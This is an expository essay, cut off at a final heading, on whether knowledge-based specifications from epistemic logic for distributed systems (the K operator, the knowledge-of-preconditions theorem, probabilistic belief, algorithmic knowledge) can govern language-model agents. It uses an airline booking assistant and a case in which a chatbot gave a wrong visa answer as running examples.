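# Whether requirements stated in terms of knowledge can govern agents that learn from data

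## Knowledge-based specifications and agents with learned parameters

A knowledge-based specification is a requirement on an agent whose conditions mention what the agent knows. "Pay only if you know that the customer has credit" is a knowledge-based specification, while "Pay only customers who have credit" is an ordinary one. Computer scientists developed such specifications from the 1980s on for distributed systems, which are networks of computers that each see only part of what is happening and coordinate by sending messages. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) describes talk about knowledge as central to the informal arguments engineers use when designing these systems. The theory grew out of efforts to make that talk precise.

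Interest in knowledge-based specifications has returned with AI agents, programs built around a language model that call tools and take actions for a user. Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, list knowledge and belief among the less explored kinds of requirement for such agents. They are concerned about agents that act on knowledge they do not have. The designers of older systems could say exactly what information each component held, but a language model gets much of what it seems to know from training, which spreads that information through a huge number of numerical parameters that nobody wrote. It is an open question whether a requirement stated in terms of knowledge still has a definite meaning for such an agent, and whether anyone could enforce it.

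### Why designers specify by knowledge

Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, gives the case of a bank whose cash machines may pay only customers with good credit. Alice has plenty of money in her account, but on the day she wants some of it the machine cannot reach the rest of the bank, and it refuses her. This looks like a fault, since paying Alice would have broken no rule. But the machine has the same information whether Alice's account is full or empty, so a machine that pays her in the one case will pay her in the other. The only safe policy is to pay when the machine knows that the customer has credit. The bank's rule was about accounts and never mentioned knowledge; the knowledge condition came along with it. (Moses turns this reasoning into a general theorem linking action and knowledge.)

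Designers sometimes want a requirement to refer to what an agent knows. Temporal logic, the usual language for requirements on systems that run indefinitely, can express what must happen and when, but it cannot refer to an agent's uncertainty. In *Synthesis from Knowledge-Based Specifications*, van der Meyden and Vardi (2013) give the example of a computer that must acknowledge a message as soon as it knows that the message has arrived. They write this as □(K received → ack), where □ means "always" and K means "the agent knows that".

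In the same notation, the cash machine's rule is □(pay → K credit), with the arrow reversed. This is a permission requirement, which allows an agent to act only if it knows a given fact. The acknowledgement rule is a duty requirement, which obliges an agent to act whenever it knows a given fact. An agent that knows nothing is therefore never allowed to act under a permission requirement, but it satisfies every duty requirement by doing nothing.

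### Runs, systems and the operator K

A run is one complete possible history of the agents and their environment. Formally, it is a function r that maps each time t = 0, 1, 2, ... to a snapshot of every agent and the environment. A system R is the set of runs that the designer considers possible, and a point (r, t) is time t in run r. Each snapshot contains a local state for every agent, which is all the information the agent can use to choose its action at that time. The cash machine's local state might be the card number, the sum requested and any reply from the bank.

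Two points are indistinguishable to an agent if its local state is the same at both. Write the local state at (r, t) as ℓ(r, t). Then the definition of knowledge is:

K φ holds at (r, t) in R exactly when φ holds at every point (r′, t′) of R with ℓ(r′, t′) = ℓ(r, t).

An agent knows a fact if the fact holds at every point consistent with the agent's information. The actual point is always one of these, so an agent cannot know something false.

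Suppose the line is down in two runs of R, and Alice has credit in one but an empty account in the other. The machine has the same local state in both runs, since it has her card and her request but no reply. Because credit is false in one of these runs, K credit is false in both. If the line works and the reply "good credit" arrives, the machine knows that Alice has credit, provided that no run of R contains that reply together with an empty account.

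That "if" matters because what an agent knows depends on which histories the designer counts as possible. In an example from Moses, Alice sends Bob a message at time 1, and it reaches him at time 2. Alice does not know at time 2 that it arrived if the system sometimes loses messages, but she does if every message takes exactly one step. Her memory and the actual history are the same in both systems, which differ only in what else could have happened.

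### Knowledge-based programs and logical omniscience

A knowledge-based program is a program with explicit tests for knowledge. Halpern's *A Note on Knowledge-Based Programs and Specifications* gives a small example that repeats "if K(x = 0) then add 1 to y" forever. If the agent can see x, the K makes no difference, and the program could test x directly. Now suppose the agent can't see x. If x could have started at any value, the agent never knows that x is 0, so y never changes. If x could only have started at 0, the agent always knows that x is 0, so the same program adds 1 to y at every step.

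What the agents do depends on what they know, which depends on which runs are possible, which in turn depends on what the agents do. Halpern handles this circularity by looking for a fixed point. Evaluating the knowledge tests in a candidate system R yields an ordinary protocol, a function from local states to actions. If the runs of this protocol in the given setting are exactly the runs in R, then R represents the program. Depending on the program and the setting, there may be no such system, one, or several.

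A knowledge-based program is therefore closer to a specification than to an executable program. It defines which systems count as correct, and the engineer still has to find an ordinary program that generates one. But it lets the engineer leave out implementation details. In Halpern's broadcast example, any computer that knows the value passes it to each neighbour unless it knows that the neighbour already has it. This rule is correct for any connected network, even if lines lose messages, provided that a message sent often enough eventually gets through. It also suggests ways to avoid redundant messages, such as adding a header that lists which computers have already received the value.

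A knowledge-based specification constrains a whole system, whereas an ordinary specification usually constrains single runs. Halpern gives the example of a database that must answer "Yes" to a query if it knows the statement to be true, "No" if it knows it to be false, and "I don't know" otherwise. One cannot tell from the log of a single session whether the database complied, because compliance depends on which other runs could have produced the same local state.

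Under the definition of K, if a fact holds at every point the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one, so does everything that follows from it. The agent therefore knows all the logical consequences of what it knows, and every logical truth, a property called logical omniscience. For example, a cash machine with a very large number in its memory knows that number's prime factors, though it has no means of computing them. Halpern, Moses and Vardi's *Algorithmic Knowledge* explains that this caused little trouble for distributed systems, because the designer ascribed the knowledge and nobody supposed that the machine had computed it. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi's earlier *What Can Machines Know?* says more bluntly that a process cannot answer questions based on such knowledge, which exists for the designer's use. Knowledge in the sense of K is now called implicit knowledge. For agents that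 must work out what they know before they act, Halpern and colleagues added algorithmic knowledge, which an agent has if its own procedure answers "Yes" when asked about the fact.

### What changes with a language model

A language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Its output depends on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model. Its output also depends on the context, which is the text and tool results available to the model when it produces that output. *Infinite-Parameter LLMs* (Hernández-Lobato, 2026) describes the conventional arrangement, in which facts that a user supplies go into the prompt, the model processes them again at every request, and they are gone when the request ends.

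In an ordinary language model, the parameters are the same at every moment and only the context varies. This is beginning to change. Hernández-Lobato proposes a design that uses live data to adjust the weights during a session, and *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) reports experiments in which a model edits its own parameters. For such models, the parameters would be a part of the local state that changes over time.

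The outputs are also samples. The network assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text and the software draws one, so the same context may lead to a cancelled booking in one run and a question to the user in another. Experimenters therefore report rates. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran each agent in their main group 80 times in every test condition and measured the share of runs in which it took the action. Sampling alone does not put language models outside the theory, because Halpern's protocols may be nondeterministic, allowing several actions in one local state. Barke and Murali compare sampling to a thread scheduler, the part of an operating system that decides which task runs next. Software has long offered predictable behaviour on top of such mechanisms. But sampling does mean we cannot assume there is a single answer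 the model would give if asked.

The bigger difference is in how well people can interpret the local state. The bank's engineers know what the reply "good credit" means because they wrote the protocol that sends it, but no one knows what learned parameters mean in this way. Researchers therefore distinguish two kinds of knowledge. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) uses "parametric knowledge" for what a model acquires in training and stores in its weights, and "contextual knowledge" for what it gets from the material it is given.

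A model's parameters can conflict with the text in its context, and contradictory training texts can also make the parameters inconsistent. Augenstein's group tested how easily a text in the context changes a model's answers. Contradicting a permanent fact changed the answers more than contradicting a fact that changes over time or that people dispute, which is the reverse of what one would want. The result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to keep a model up to date by putting the latest rules in its context, since rules change over time.

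### An airline assistant under two rules

Suppose an airline gives a language model access to its booking system and puts it under two rules.

- **Rule 1 (permission):** cancel a reservation only if you know that exactly one reservation fits the request.
- **Rule 2 (duty):** if you know that the traveller's destination requires a visa, warn the traveller.

In symbols, these are □(cancel → K unique) and □(K visa → warn), which have the same form as the cash machine's rule and the acknowledgement rule. The assistant reads the number of matching reservations from a tool, but the visa requirement has to come from its parameters unless somebody supplies it.

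Zhao and colleagues tested the case behind Rule 1. Someone wants Sophia Silva's flight cancelled. The agent's search shows one booking under that name but reports a total of two, so the booking shown may belong to a different Sophia Silva. Like the bank's engineers, an engineer here can inspect the search result and the search tool's code to work out which states of the database could have produced that result. If the tool lists every match and lists one, exactly one reservation fits. If the tool returns only the first match, there could be a second reservation, so the assistant is in the same position as the cash machine with the line down and must not cancel, however confident it sounds.

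Rule 2 also has a real case behind it. In March 2025, OECD's *ChatGPT visa error strands Australian author at airport* (2025) recorded that Mark Pollard, an Australian, asked ChatGPT about travelling to Chile and was told he needed no visa. He did need one, so he got stuck at the airport and missed a conference. The error is unlikely to stay rare. In DFAT's *Interview with Cameron Furlong, 2SER The Daily*, the Australian government cited the case alongside its survey of 2,000 Australians aged 18 to 30, which found that one in three used AI when planning travel abroad.

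If ChatGPT had been subject to Rule 2, whether it broke the rule would have depended on what its parameters held, although Pollard would have missed his conference either way. If the parameters held nothing about Chile's requirements for Australians, ChatGPT had no duty to warn him and complied with the rule while giving a false answer. If they held the requirement, and a differently worded question would have brought it out, ChatGPT arguably knew and failed to warn him.

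An agent can also lose knowledge when the world changes, even if its parameters stay the same. Chile dropped the visa requirement for short visits by Australians in September 2025, but a model trained on older text may still warn Australians that they need a visa. Since K applies only to truths, what was knowledge in August was no longer knowledge in October.

### Three questions and four views

One of the three questions at issue is ascription, or whether there is a definite fact about what the assistant knows and what settles it. To apply K to the visa requirement, someone has to choose the system R. If Chile requires a visa in every run of R, then every agent in R knows it, including the cash machine. If R contains runs with a different visa policy but the same parameters and context, then the assistant does not know it, however reliably it answers. To get a sensible result, the designer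 would have to include runs in which a different policy led to different training text and so to different parameters, and it is far from clear that anyone could specify those runs.

Another is whether querying a model is a good way to find out what it knows. *Task Matters* (2025) credits a model with a fact only if it gives the same answer under every variation of the prompt and rejects the alternatives, with the software always choosing the most probable next piece of text instead of sampling. The paper treats the result as a conservative lower bound. A less strict procedure would credit the same model with more facts, so whether an assistant breaches Rule 2 could depend on the procedure used.

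The remaining question is whether an outsider can establish that the assistant complied. For Rule 1, the search tool's logs provide much of the evidence. For Rule 2, an outsider who sees no warning in a conversation cannot tell from that whether the assistant broke the rule or did not know there was anything to warn about.

People who think about these questions can take four views.

- Designers can go on ascribing knowledge from outside, by choosing a system of runs and applying K, whatever happens inside the network.
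- A query procedure, meaning any fixed way of putting questions to a model and turning its outputs into a verdict, can serve as the agent's own knowledge algorithm.
- Knowledge must be found in the network's internal representations, for instance with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property such as the truth of a statement from the network's internal activity.
- Requirements should refer to recorded evidence, the observations and tool results that sit in a log outside the model, and leave the model's knowledge out of it.

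The third view has a precedent in an older AI tradition that ascribed knowledge to a machine according to what its data structures contained, which Fagin and colleagues contrast with their own approach. The fourth is close to Barke and Murali's suggestion of blocking any action that rests on a belief the agent could not have derived from its observable history. If the rules are rewritten in terms of recorded evidence, Rule 1 barely changes, while Rule 2 would need a duty to look up the visa requirement.

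## The view that designers can ascribe knowledge from outside

A designer who takes this view treats a language model like any other component of a system. The definition of K requires only a set of runs and a local state, so it applies regardless of how the local state stores information or whether the agent uses that information.

Moses uses a bedside lamp to show that a designer can ascribe knowledge even to an object that computes nothing. A switch in the OFF position knows that the lamp is dark, because the lamp is dark at every point where the switch is off. In the ON position, the switch knows that the lamp is shining only if no run contains a burnt-out bulb or a faulty cord. The switch's knowledge is a relation between its position and the histories that the designer considers possible.

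A language model also has a local state, made up of its parameters and its context. Nobody can read the parameters, but K still applies because it depends only on which points share them. Fagin and colleagues add that the logical properties philosophers dispute in human knowledge are uncontroversial for this external notion. One such property is that an agent that does not know something knows that it does not know. People often lack this property, but every agent has it under K, because whether K visa holds depends on the local state alone. K visa therefore holds at all the points the agent cannot tell apart or at none of them.

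The result is odd as a description of a mind, since an assistant might "know that it does not know" whether Chile requires a visa and still tell a traveller with complete confidence that no visa is needed. But it is harmless as an account of the information the assistant has. Halpern and Moses think there is no unique correct answer to what it means for a processor to know a fact, and that different interpretations suit different applications. A defender of K therefore only has to show that it is useful for governing agents, and the best evidence for that is a theorem.

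### The Knowledge of Preconditions theorem

A fact ψ is a necessary condition for an action in a system R if ψ holds at every point of R where the agent performs the action. Moses calls an action conscious if the agent's local state determines whether the agent performs it. In other words, at two points with the same local state, the agent performs the action at both or at neither. (The word has nothing to do with awareness here.) The theorem is:

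If an action is conscious for an agent in R, and ψ is a necessary condition for the action in R, then the agent's knowing ψ (K ψ) is also a necessary condition for the action in R.

To prove it, suppose the agent performs the action at (r, t) without knowing ψ. By the definition of K, there is a point (r′, t′) in R with ℓ(r′, t′) = ℓ(r, t) at which ψ is false. The action is conscious, so the agent also performs it at (r′, t′). This contradicts the assumption that ψ is a necessary condition for the action.

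The proof covers every correct implementation of a task, including those by engineers who have never heard of the theory. It also covers agents that nobody engineered. Moses argues, for example, that if a jellyfish never stings itself, the cell that fires the sting must know that it is not touching the jellyfish's body.

In another of his examples, four computers stand in a line, each with a number, and Computer 1 must print the largest number and nothing else. Its own number is 75, and its neighbour sends it the number 100. If each computer, starting from the far end, passes along the larger of its own number and the one it received, Computer 1 can print 100. If the neighbour only reports its own number, Computer 1 cannot print 100 yet, because there could be a 150 further down the line. If Computer 1 cannot rule out a fifth computer, even seeing all four numbers is not enough. The programs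 for these cases have little in common, but in any correct one Computer 1 prints a number only when it knows that the number is the largest.

Preconditions accumulate when agents depend on one another. Suppose a rebooking assistant may act only after a cancelling assistant has acted, and the cancelling assistant may act only if its search matched exactly one reservation. If both actions are conscious and each assistant remembers its own, then by a further theorem of Moses's, the rebooking assistant must know that the cancelling assistant knew there was one match. Any correct pair of assistants will satisfy this condition, even though the airline never asked for it.

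### Why a duty needs the K and a permission does not

Without the K, Rule 1 becomes □(cancel → unique), which means "cancel only if exactly one reservation fits". The original rule, □(cancel → K unique), entails this version because an agent can only know what is true. By the theorem, the converse holds if the assistant's local state determines whether it cancels. The two versions then allow the same systems, so the airline can drop the K. If its engineers build an assistant that cancels only when exactly one reservation fits, it will also cancel only when it knows that exactly one fits.

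Rule 2 is different. Without the K, it becomes □(visa → warn), or "warn if the destination requires a visa". This version entails Rule 2, □(K visa → warn), again because knowledge is always true, but Rule 2 does not entail it. If Chile requires a visa, an assistant that has no information about Chile and says nothing satisfies Rule 2 but breaks the version without the K.

Applying the theorem to silence shows how much stricter the plain version is. If the local state determines whether the assistant warns, it also determines whether the assistant stays silent. Under □(visa → warn), the assistant may stay silent only if the destination requires no visa, so by the theorem it may stay silent only if it knows that the destination requires no visa. The plain version therefore amounts to □(¬K ¬visa → warn), or "warn unless you know that the destination requires no visa".

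ChatGPT's answer to Mark Pollard would have violated the plain version of the requirement, whatever information its parameters held. Some airlines might prefer that version. But it would require the assistant to warn about every destination it was unsure of, and travellers who see a warning on every trip may stop reading the warnings.

No other ordinary requirement, meaning one that each run satisfies or breaks by itself, can replace Rule 2 either. Take a run r in which Chile requires a visa and the assistant is silent. In the system that contains only r, the assistant knows about the visa, so it breaks Rule 2. Now add a run r′ in which the assistant has the same local states and is also silent, but Chile requires no visa. In this larger system the assistant no longer knows whether Chile requires a visa, so it complies with Rule 2. But if r breaks an ordinary requirement, every system containing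 r breaks it too.

Logicians who study obligation have also found that they need a knowledge operator. In *The Logic of Knowledge Based Obligation*, Pacuit, Parikh and Cogan describe a physician, Uma, who has no obligation to treat her ill neighbour until his daughter tells her about the illness. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (2019) starts from a similar idea, that a doctor who ought to stop a patient's bleeding but does not know how is excused.

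But ignorance is not always an excuse. In another example from Pacuit and colleagues, a patient has a heart attack in a hospital, and the hospital cannot plead ignorance because it is obliged to be aware of her condition at all times. An airline that sells tickets to Chile is arguably more like the hospital than like Uma. If so, Rule 2 is too weak on its own, and the airline would also need a rule requiring the assistant to find out.

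A duty to warn may also depend on what the other person knows. *From Actions to Obligations* (2026) models a clinician who knows that a patient is allergic to a drug, and a colleague who does not know this and must choose between two drugs. Without further information, the colleague ought to choose the drug that is wrong for this patient. The clinician values that outcome at 0 and the alternative at 40, and so ought to speak up. Such a duty would be hard to state without an operator for knowledge.

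### What sampling does to the theorem

In the theorem's proof, only the step that carries the action over from (r, t) to (r′, t′) uses the premise that the action is conscious. This step can fail if software draws a model's output at random. Consider a system of two runs in which the assistant gets the same ambiguous search result. In one run, exactly one reservation fits and the draw produces a cancellation. In the other, two reservations fit and the draw produces a question to the user. The assistant never cancels wrongly in this system, but when it cancels, it is right by chance and does not know that only one reservation fits.

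The system leaves out some possible runs. If the draw can produce a cancellation in this local state, it can do so when two reservations fit, and a system that includes this possibility contains a wrong cancellation. With such runs included, the theorem holds for facts that the draw cannot affect, such as the number of reservations. Moses mentions variants of his theorem for nondeterministic protocols.

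The rescued theorem is of little use to the airline, though, because a language model normally gives every possible next piece of text a probability above zero. Unless the software cuts off the unlikely pieces, the assistant has some tiny chance of cancelling in any local state where it can cancel at all. One such state in which it is unsure is enough to break the rule □(cancel → unique).

The designer could instead include the random draws in the local state, as Halpern and Moses do for randomised protocols, where a processor's history includes its coin tosses. Cancelling is then a conscious action again. The draws carry no information about the bookings, so including them doesn't change what the assistant knows about the bookings.

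Another option is to switch sampling off, so that the software always picks the most probable next piece of text, but its output can still vary. Computers round when they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of the result. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that this order depends on which requests a server processes together. When two candidate pieces of text are nearly tied, the rounding difference can change which one the software picks. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) tested two small, older models with sampling off and found that, when a prompt was repeated exactly, gpt-4o-mini produced different outputs about a quarter of the time and llama3.1-8b less than a tenth of the time.

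According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), the computation can be deterministic for a given batch of requests, but a user's request may land in a different batch each time. The assistant's action then depends partly on other customers' requests, which are not in its local state. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports that storing and reusing earlier work can also change the output. With this reuse disabled and each request sent alone, outputs repeated exactly. The paper also describes an optional deterministic mode in the serving program SGLang. An operator who wants conscious actions can therefore get close to them. As Fagin and colleagues observed in 1986, whether a system counts as deterministic can depend on how finely one analyses it.

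### The probabilistic version

Most operators will keep sampling and set a rate instead, for example that at least 99% of cancellations must be correct. Zamir and Moses (2020), in *Probably Approximately Knowing*, extend the theorem to requirements of this kind. They assign a probability to every run. An agent's degree of belief in a fact φ, written β(φ), is then the probability that φ holds given the agent's local state. Like K, this is an ascription from outside, and the agent need not calculate anything. Their main result is:

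E[β(φ) when the agent acts] = P(φ holds when the agent acts | the agent acts).

The average degree of belief with which the agent acts is equal to the proportion of cases in which it is right.

The result holds under several conditions. There are finitely many runs, each of finite length, and the agent's local state always includes the time. The agent performs the action at most once in a run, which a designer can arrange by treating "the first cancellation" and "the second cancellation" as different actions. Finally, φ must be independent of the action within each local state ℓ:

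P(φ and the agent acts | ℓ) = P(φ | ℓ) × P(the agent acts | ℓ).

This independence always holds if the local state determines the action, or if φ concerns only the past and present. The number of reservations that fit the request is a fact about the present, so the result applies to the airline's assistant even when sampling is on.

The proof groups the runs in which the agent acts by its local state when it acts. Within each group, independence ensures that φ holds in a fraction β(φ) of the runs. The average of these fractions, weighted by group size, is both the overall success rate and the average belief.

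The equation can fail without independence. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions by a fair coin toss, and let φ be the fact that it is performing the first of them. φ is true whenever the agent performs that action, but the probability of φ given the agent's local state before the toss is only ½. Zamir and Moses say this can also happen in more natural cases, such as when the action is sending a message and φ is about what the recipient does later.

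They illustrate the result with Alice and Bob, who want to fire at the same time, though each message between them has a 0.1 probability of being lost. Alice sends Bob two messages and then fires whatever happens. Bob fires if at least one message arrives, and he sends back "Yes" or "No" to tell her whether he will.

| Reply that reaches Alice | Share of runs in which she fires | Her belief that Bob is firing |
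|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.891 | 1 |
| "No" | 0.009 | 0 |
| None | 0.1 | 0.99 |

Her average belief is 0.891 + 0 + 0.099 = 0.99, and she and Bob fire together in 99% of the runs in which she fires. But in nearly 1% of those runs, she fires even though she is certain that Bob will not. If she did not fire after a "No", the success rate would rise to 99.899%.

An assistant could likewise meet a 99% target while occasionally cancelling a reservation that its own search results show to be the wrong one. To prevent this, the airline would need a condition on belief in each case, such as "cancel only if β(unique) ≥ 0.99". So once a permission requirement allows some errors, a condition on what the agent knows or believes is no longer redundant. Zamir and Moses prove that, given independence, acting only when belief reaches the threshold guarantees the target rate. But some systems meet the target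 even though the agent's belief almost never reaches the threshold.

The gap narrows as the target rises. If the success rate is at least 1 − ε², then the agent's belief is at least 1 − ε in at least a share 1 − ε of the cases in which it acts. For an assistant whose cancellations are correct 99.99% of the time, ε is 0.01, so its belief is at least 0.99 in at least 99% of those cancellations.

### Which runs should the designer include?

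These results all take the system R as given. For Rule 1, the engineers can work out most of R from the search tool's code. For Rule 2, they must decide how the visa requirement might have been different, and the answer depends almost entirely on that decision.

Halpern and Moses point out that even processors that cannot distinguish any two points know every fact that is true throughout the system. If Chile requires a visa in every run, an untrained network, whose parameters are still random numbers, knows that it does. Rule 2 therefore obliges the network to warn travellers, even though it cannot yet produce a sentence.

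To avoid this, the designer can begin each run before training, so that a different visa policy can lead to different texts and different parameters. The parameters then carry information about Chile, and an untrained network no longer counts as knowing anything about Chile's visas. For the trained assistant, K visa holds if no run in which Chile has no visa requirement produces the same parameters and context.

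Such runs are easy to find. When her neighbour's daughter reports that he is ill, Uma knows it only because no possible history contains the report without the illness. Pacuit and colleagues note that if the daughter could have lied, Uma could not infer the illness from her report. People who write about visas make mistakes and leave old pages online. If R allows for this, it will contain runs in which false texts produced the same parameters, and K visa is false. The same is true of nearly everything a model learns in training. The model cannot check its sources, because it has kept the parameters and not the texts.

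A toy calculation shows what is left. Suppose that Chile is equally likely to require a visa or not. The training texts assert the requirement with probability 0.98 if it exists and 0.04 if it does not, and the parameters depend only on whether the texts assert it. For a model whose texts did assert it,

β(visa) = (0.5 × 0.98) / (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.04) = 0.49 / 0.51 ≈ 0.96.

The model has a strong, well-founded belief, but it does not know, because the other 4% of the probability is for runs in which the texts were wrong. Rule 2 therefore never requires it to warn anyone.

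The natural repair is to replace K with a threshold, as in □(β(visa) ≥ 0.95 → warn), which would require the model above to warn. But whether the model must warn then depends on the starting probability as well as on the texts. If the designer had put the chance that a country like Chile requires a visa at 0.1, the same texts would give a belief of 0.73, and the model would not have to warn. If the designer had put it at 0.9, the belief would be above 0.99, and the model would have to warn.

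Time causes a similar problem within a single run. If the context contains no date, an assistant with fixed parameters has the same local state in August 2025 as in October, after Chile had dropped the visa requirement. So in August it did not know that a visa was required, even if every text it learned from was correct. Adding the date to the context makes the two local states different, but K visa is still false in August if R contains a run with the same local state in which Chile changed its policy in July.

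### Can anyone specify the runs of a trained model?

Critics can object that nobody could list these runs. The bank's engineers derive their runs from a protocol they wrote and a few assumptions about what can go wrong. For a language model, the list would have to cover every collection of texts that people might have written and the parameters that training on each would have produced. The threshold version also requires a probability for every run, and the figures 0.98 and 0.04 above are invented.

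A defender can reply that nobody lists the runs of a distributed system either. Designers describe the runs through assumptions that always simplify, for example that every message takes one step. The bank's engineers leave out the possibility that a clerk typed in the wrong balance. If they included it, the cash machine would never know that anyone had credit. Fagin and colleagues see a reason to state such assumptions carefully in the fact that knowledge depends on them, and they show that even the logical laws of knowledge can change when the assumptions change.

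The reply is right that the designer always chooses, but experience constrains some choices much more than others. If the bank assumes that the line never loses a message and then a message goes missing, the engineers have seen a run outside R and must revise their model. Training histories provide no comparable check, because the large model has only one and the alternatives never occur. Researchers could train many small models on altered texts and count how often the same behaviour appears, but it is unclear how much this would reveal about a large one. Two competent designers could therefore disagree about whether ChatGPT knew of Chile's visa requirement, with no observation to settle the matter.

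This hardly matters for Rule 1, because the airline can enforce the plain version without deciding what the assistant knows, as long as the assistant's actions are conscious. Ascribing knowledge from outside is least secure for duties, which depend on it, and works best for requirements that don't need it.

Duties raise a further difficulty, even if everyone agrees on R. Moses distinguishes between getting the necessary information to an agent and making sure that the agent detects that it has it. An assistant that recognises only some of the states in which it knows that one reservation fits can still obey Rule 1, by cancelling only in those states. To obey Rule 2, it must recognise every state in which it knows about a visa, however hard that is to work out from its parameters. K is defined without regard to this difficulty, so a duty stated in terms of K may require a computation that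 the assistant cannot perform. The obvious remedy is to count only the knowledge that the agent can compute.

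## The view that a query procedure can serve as the agent's knowledge algorithm

Halpern and colleagues proposed this remedy in 1994 for agents that have to act on what they know. Encryption shows why such agents need it. A spy who intercepts an encrypted message implicitly knows its contents, because the encrypted text determines the original, but cannot use that knowledge without the key. Pucella's *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* therefore uses implicit knowledge for specifications and computed knowledge for what agents can act on. Rule 2 needs both because it is a specification that the assistant has to carry out.

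The obvious way to find out what a language model knows is to ask it, so a fixed query procedure could serve as the knowledge algorithm. On this view, the assistant knows that Chile requires a visa if the procedure returns "Yes". Anyone with access to the model can run the procedure without listing all the training texts that people might have written.

### The operator X

Halpern and colleagues split an agent's local state into a pair (A, d). A is the agent's knowledge algorithm and d is its data, meaning everything else in the local state. Given a fact φ and the data d, the algorithm returns "Yes", "No" or "?". Algorithmic knowledge is then:

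X φ holds at a point exactly when A(φ, d) = "Yes", where (A, d) is the agent's local state at that point.

The answer "No" means that the agent does not know φ, though φ may be true or false. "?" means that the agent cannot work out whether it knows φ.

An agent can have algorithmic knowledge of a number without algorithmic knowledge of its prime factors, so it need not be logically omniscient. And because A and d both belong to the local state, a program can test for X φ by running A. Halpern and colleagues call programs with such tests algorithmic programs, and they suspect that engineers often have these in mind when they talk about knowledge. An engineer who says "once the sender knows that the receiver has the message, it stops sending it" usually means that the sender stops when an acknowledgement arrives. A message from a third computer may already imply that the receiver has it, but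 nobody programs the sender to look for such clues.

The definition does not require the answers to be correct. An algorithm could return "Yes" to every question, so X by itself describes belief. Two further properties connect X to K.

- A is sound if, at every point where the agent uses it, "Yes" implies K φ and "No" implies ¬K φ.
- A is complete if it always returns "Yes" or "No".

If the algorithm is sound, X φ implies K φ, and if it is also complete, the two coincide. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since an algorithm that always returns "?" is sound. Most applications don't need completeness for every fact at every point, so Halpern and colleagues also define completeness relative to a set of facts and a set of data. The airline needs definite answers about only two facts, and only in the states where the assistant is about to cancel something or is dealing with a traveller's destination.

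### Having an algorithm

We would say that an agent can compute what it knows only if it knows which algorithm to use. If one algorithm always returns "Yes" and another always returns "No", then at any point one of them is right about whether the agent knows φ. The agent could run either without knowing which is right. Halpern and colleagues deal with this by making the algorithm part of the agent's local state, so that the only algorithm there is the one the agent actually uses.

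An investigator looking into Mark Pollard's case could easily credit ChatGPT with knowledge that was her own. Knowing that Chile required a visa, she might try different wordings until ChatGPT agreed. It might answer "yes" to "Australians need a visa for Chile, don't they?", but it might give the same answer for any country. She would have shown that some prompt leads to the right answer, but she could pick out that prompt only because she already knew the answer. To show that the model had the knowledge, she would have to fix the wording in advance and also try it on countries that require no visa.

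*Cognitive Training for Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It defines a model's explicit knowledge as the tasks the model solves with high enough probability by generating text within a fixed computing budget. The model's implicit knowledge is the tasks that some algorithm could solve within a budget, given access to the model's probabilities. The assistant has that algorithm only if someone has built it in.

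Engineers can make the query procedure part of the assistant by having the airline's software put a fixed question to the model before each action and use the reply. If the procedure is only run by an auditor a month later, it is not part of the assistant, and the auditor needs some further reason to think that the result describes the assistant as it was when it acted.

### Four ways to ask

| Procedure | When it returns "Yes" |
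|---|---|
| Asking directly | The model answers "yes" to "Does Chile require a visa for Australians?" |
| Sampling repeatedly | The model answers "yes" often enough when asked the same question several times |
| Reading probabilities | The network gives "yes" a high enough probability as the next word |
| Paraphrasing | The model answers "yes" to several wordings of the question |

These procedures can give conflicting results. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared methods of this kind on 99 trivia questions and concluded that they are not interchangeable measurements of one quantity. So "X visa" has no definite meaning until the airline names the procedure, including the wording, the number of samples and the threshold.

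The procedure also has to translate the replies. When a model answers "no" to the question about Chile, its answer means that Chile does not require a visa, whereas a knowledge algorithm's "No" means that the agent lacks knowledge. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* differs on this point and takes "No" to mean that the agent has computed that the fact is false. A model that tends to agree with its user may also answer "yes" both to "Do Australians need a visa?" and to "Can Australians enter without a visa?". In *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, Halpern and Pucella say that an algorithm respects negation if it gives opposite answers about a fact and its negation. A query procedure can enforce this by asking both questions and returning "?" if the replies conflict.

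A worse problem with asking directly is that the assistant could never break Rule 2. Suppose a traveller asks whether Chile requires a visa, and the airline treats the reply as the test of what the assistant knows. If the assistant answers "yes", it has warned the traveller, and if it answers "no", it lacks algorithmic knowledge and has no duty to warn. The wrong answer that stranded Pollard would therefore excuse ChatGPT. The assistant can break the rule only if the procedure sometimes returns "Yes" when the reply to the traveller is wrong, perhaps because it uses better wording or allows more time. But the more the query differs from the traveller's conversation, the less clear it is that both involve the same knowledge.

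### Skills and facts in the same parameters

Halpern and colleagues meant the pair (A, d) to separate knowing how from knowing that. An expert and a novice at blackjack may see the same cards, but the expert has a better algorithm for deciding whether to draw another. A player who also remembers the cards from earlier rounds has more data.

The natural way to divide a language model is to treat its parameters and software as the algorithm and its context as the data. This works well for Rule 1, because the search result is in the context and the ability to read it is in the parameters. Under Rule 2, however, the fact about Chile is also in the parameters, which were meant to hold skills. The airline could instead count the parameters as data, but then the ability to read a search result would also count as data.

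*Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) reserves the word "explicit" for knowledge in a medium that is separate from the agent and that people can read, cite and revise. By that standard everything in the parameters is implicit, including both facts about how things are related and whatever makes the model's prose fluent. Researchers can sometimes trace a fact to specific computations, but this is much less than sorting all the parameters into facts and skills.

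Halpern and colleagues partly anticipated this. They note that a cryptographic key can count as data or as part of the decryption procedure, and that the designer should choose whichever suits the application. The choice doesn't affect X, because the output is the same either way, but it does affect soundness, which covers every point where the agent uses A. If A is only the software that runs the network, it also runs untrained networks, and their answers would make it unsound. The designer would have to restrict the soundness test to one set of parameters, which amounts to counting them as part of the algorithm. Even then, a "Yes" about Chile would be unsound if the context contained no date, because the algorithm would still answer "Yes" after the visa requirement had ended.

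### Which local state does the question reach?

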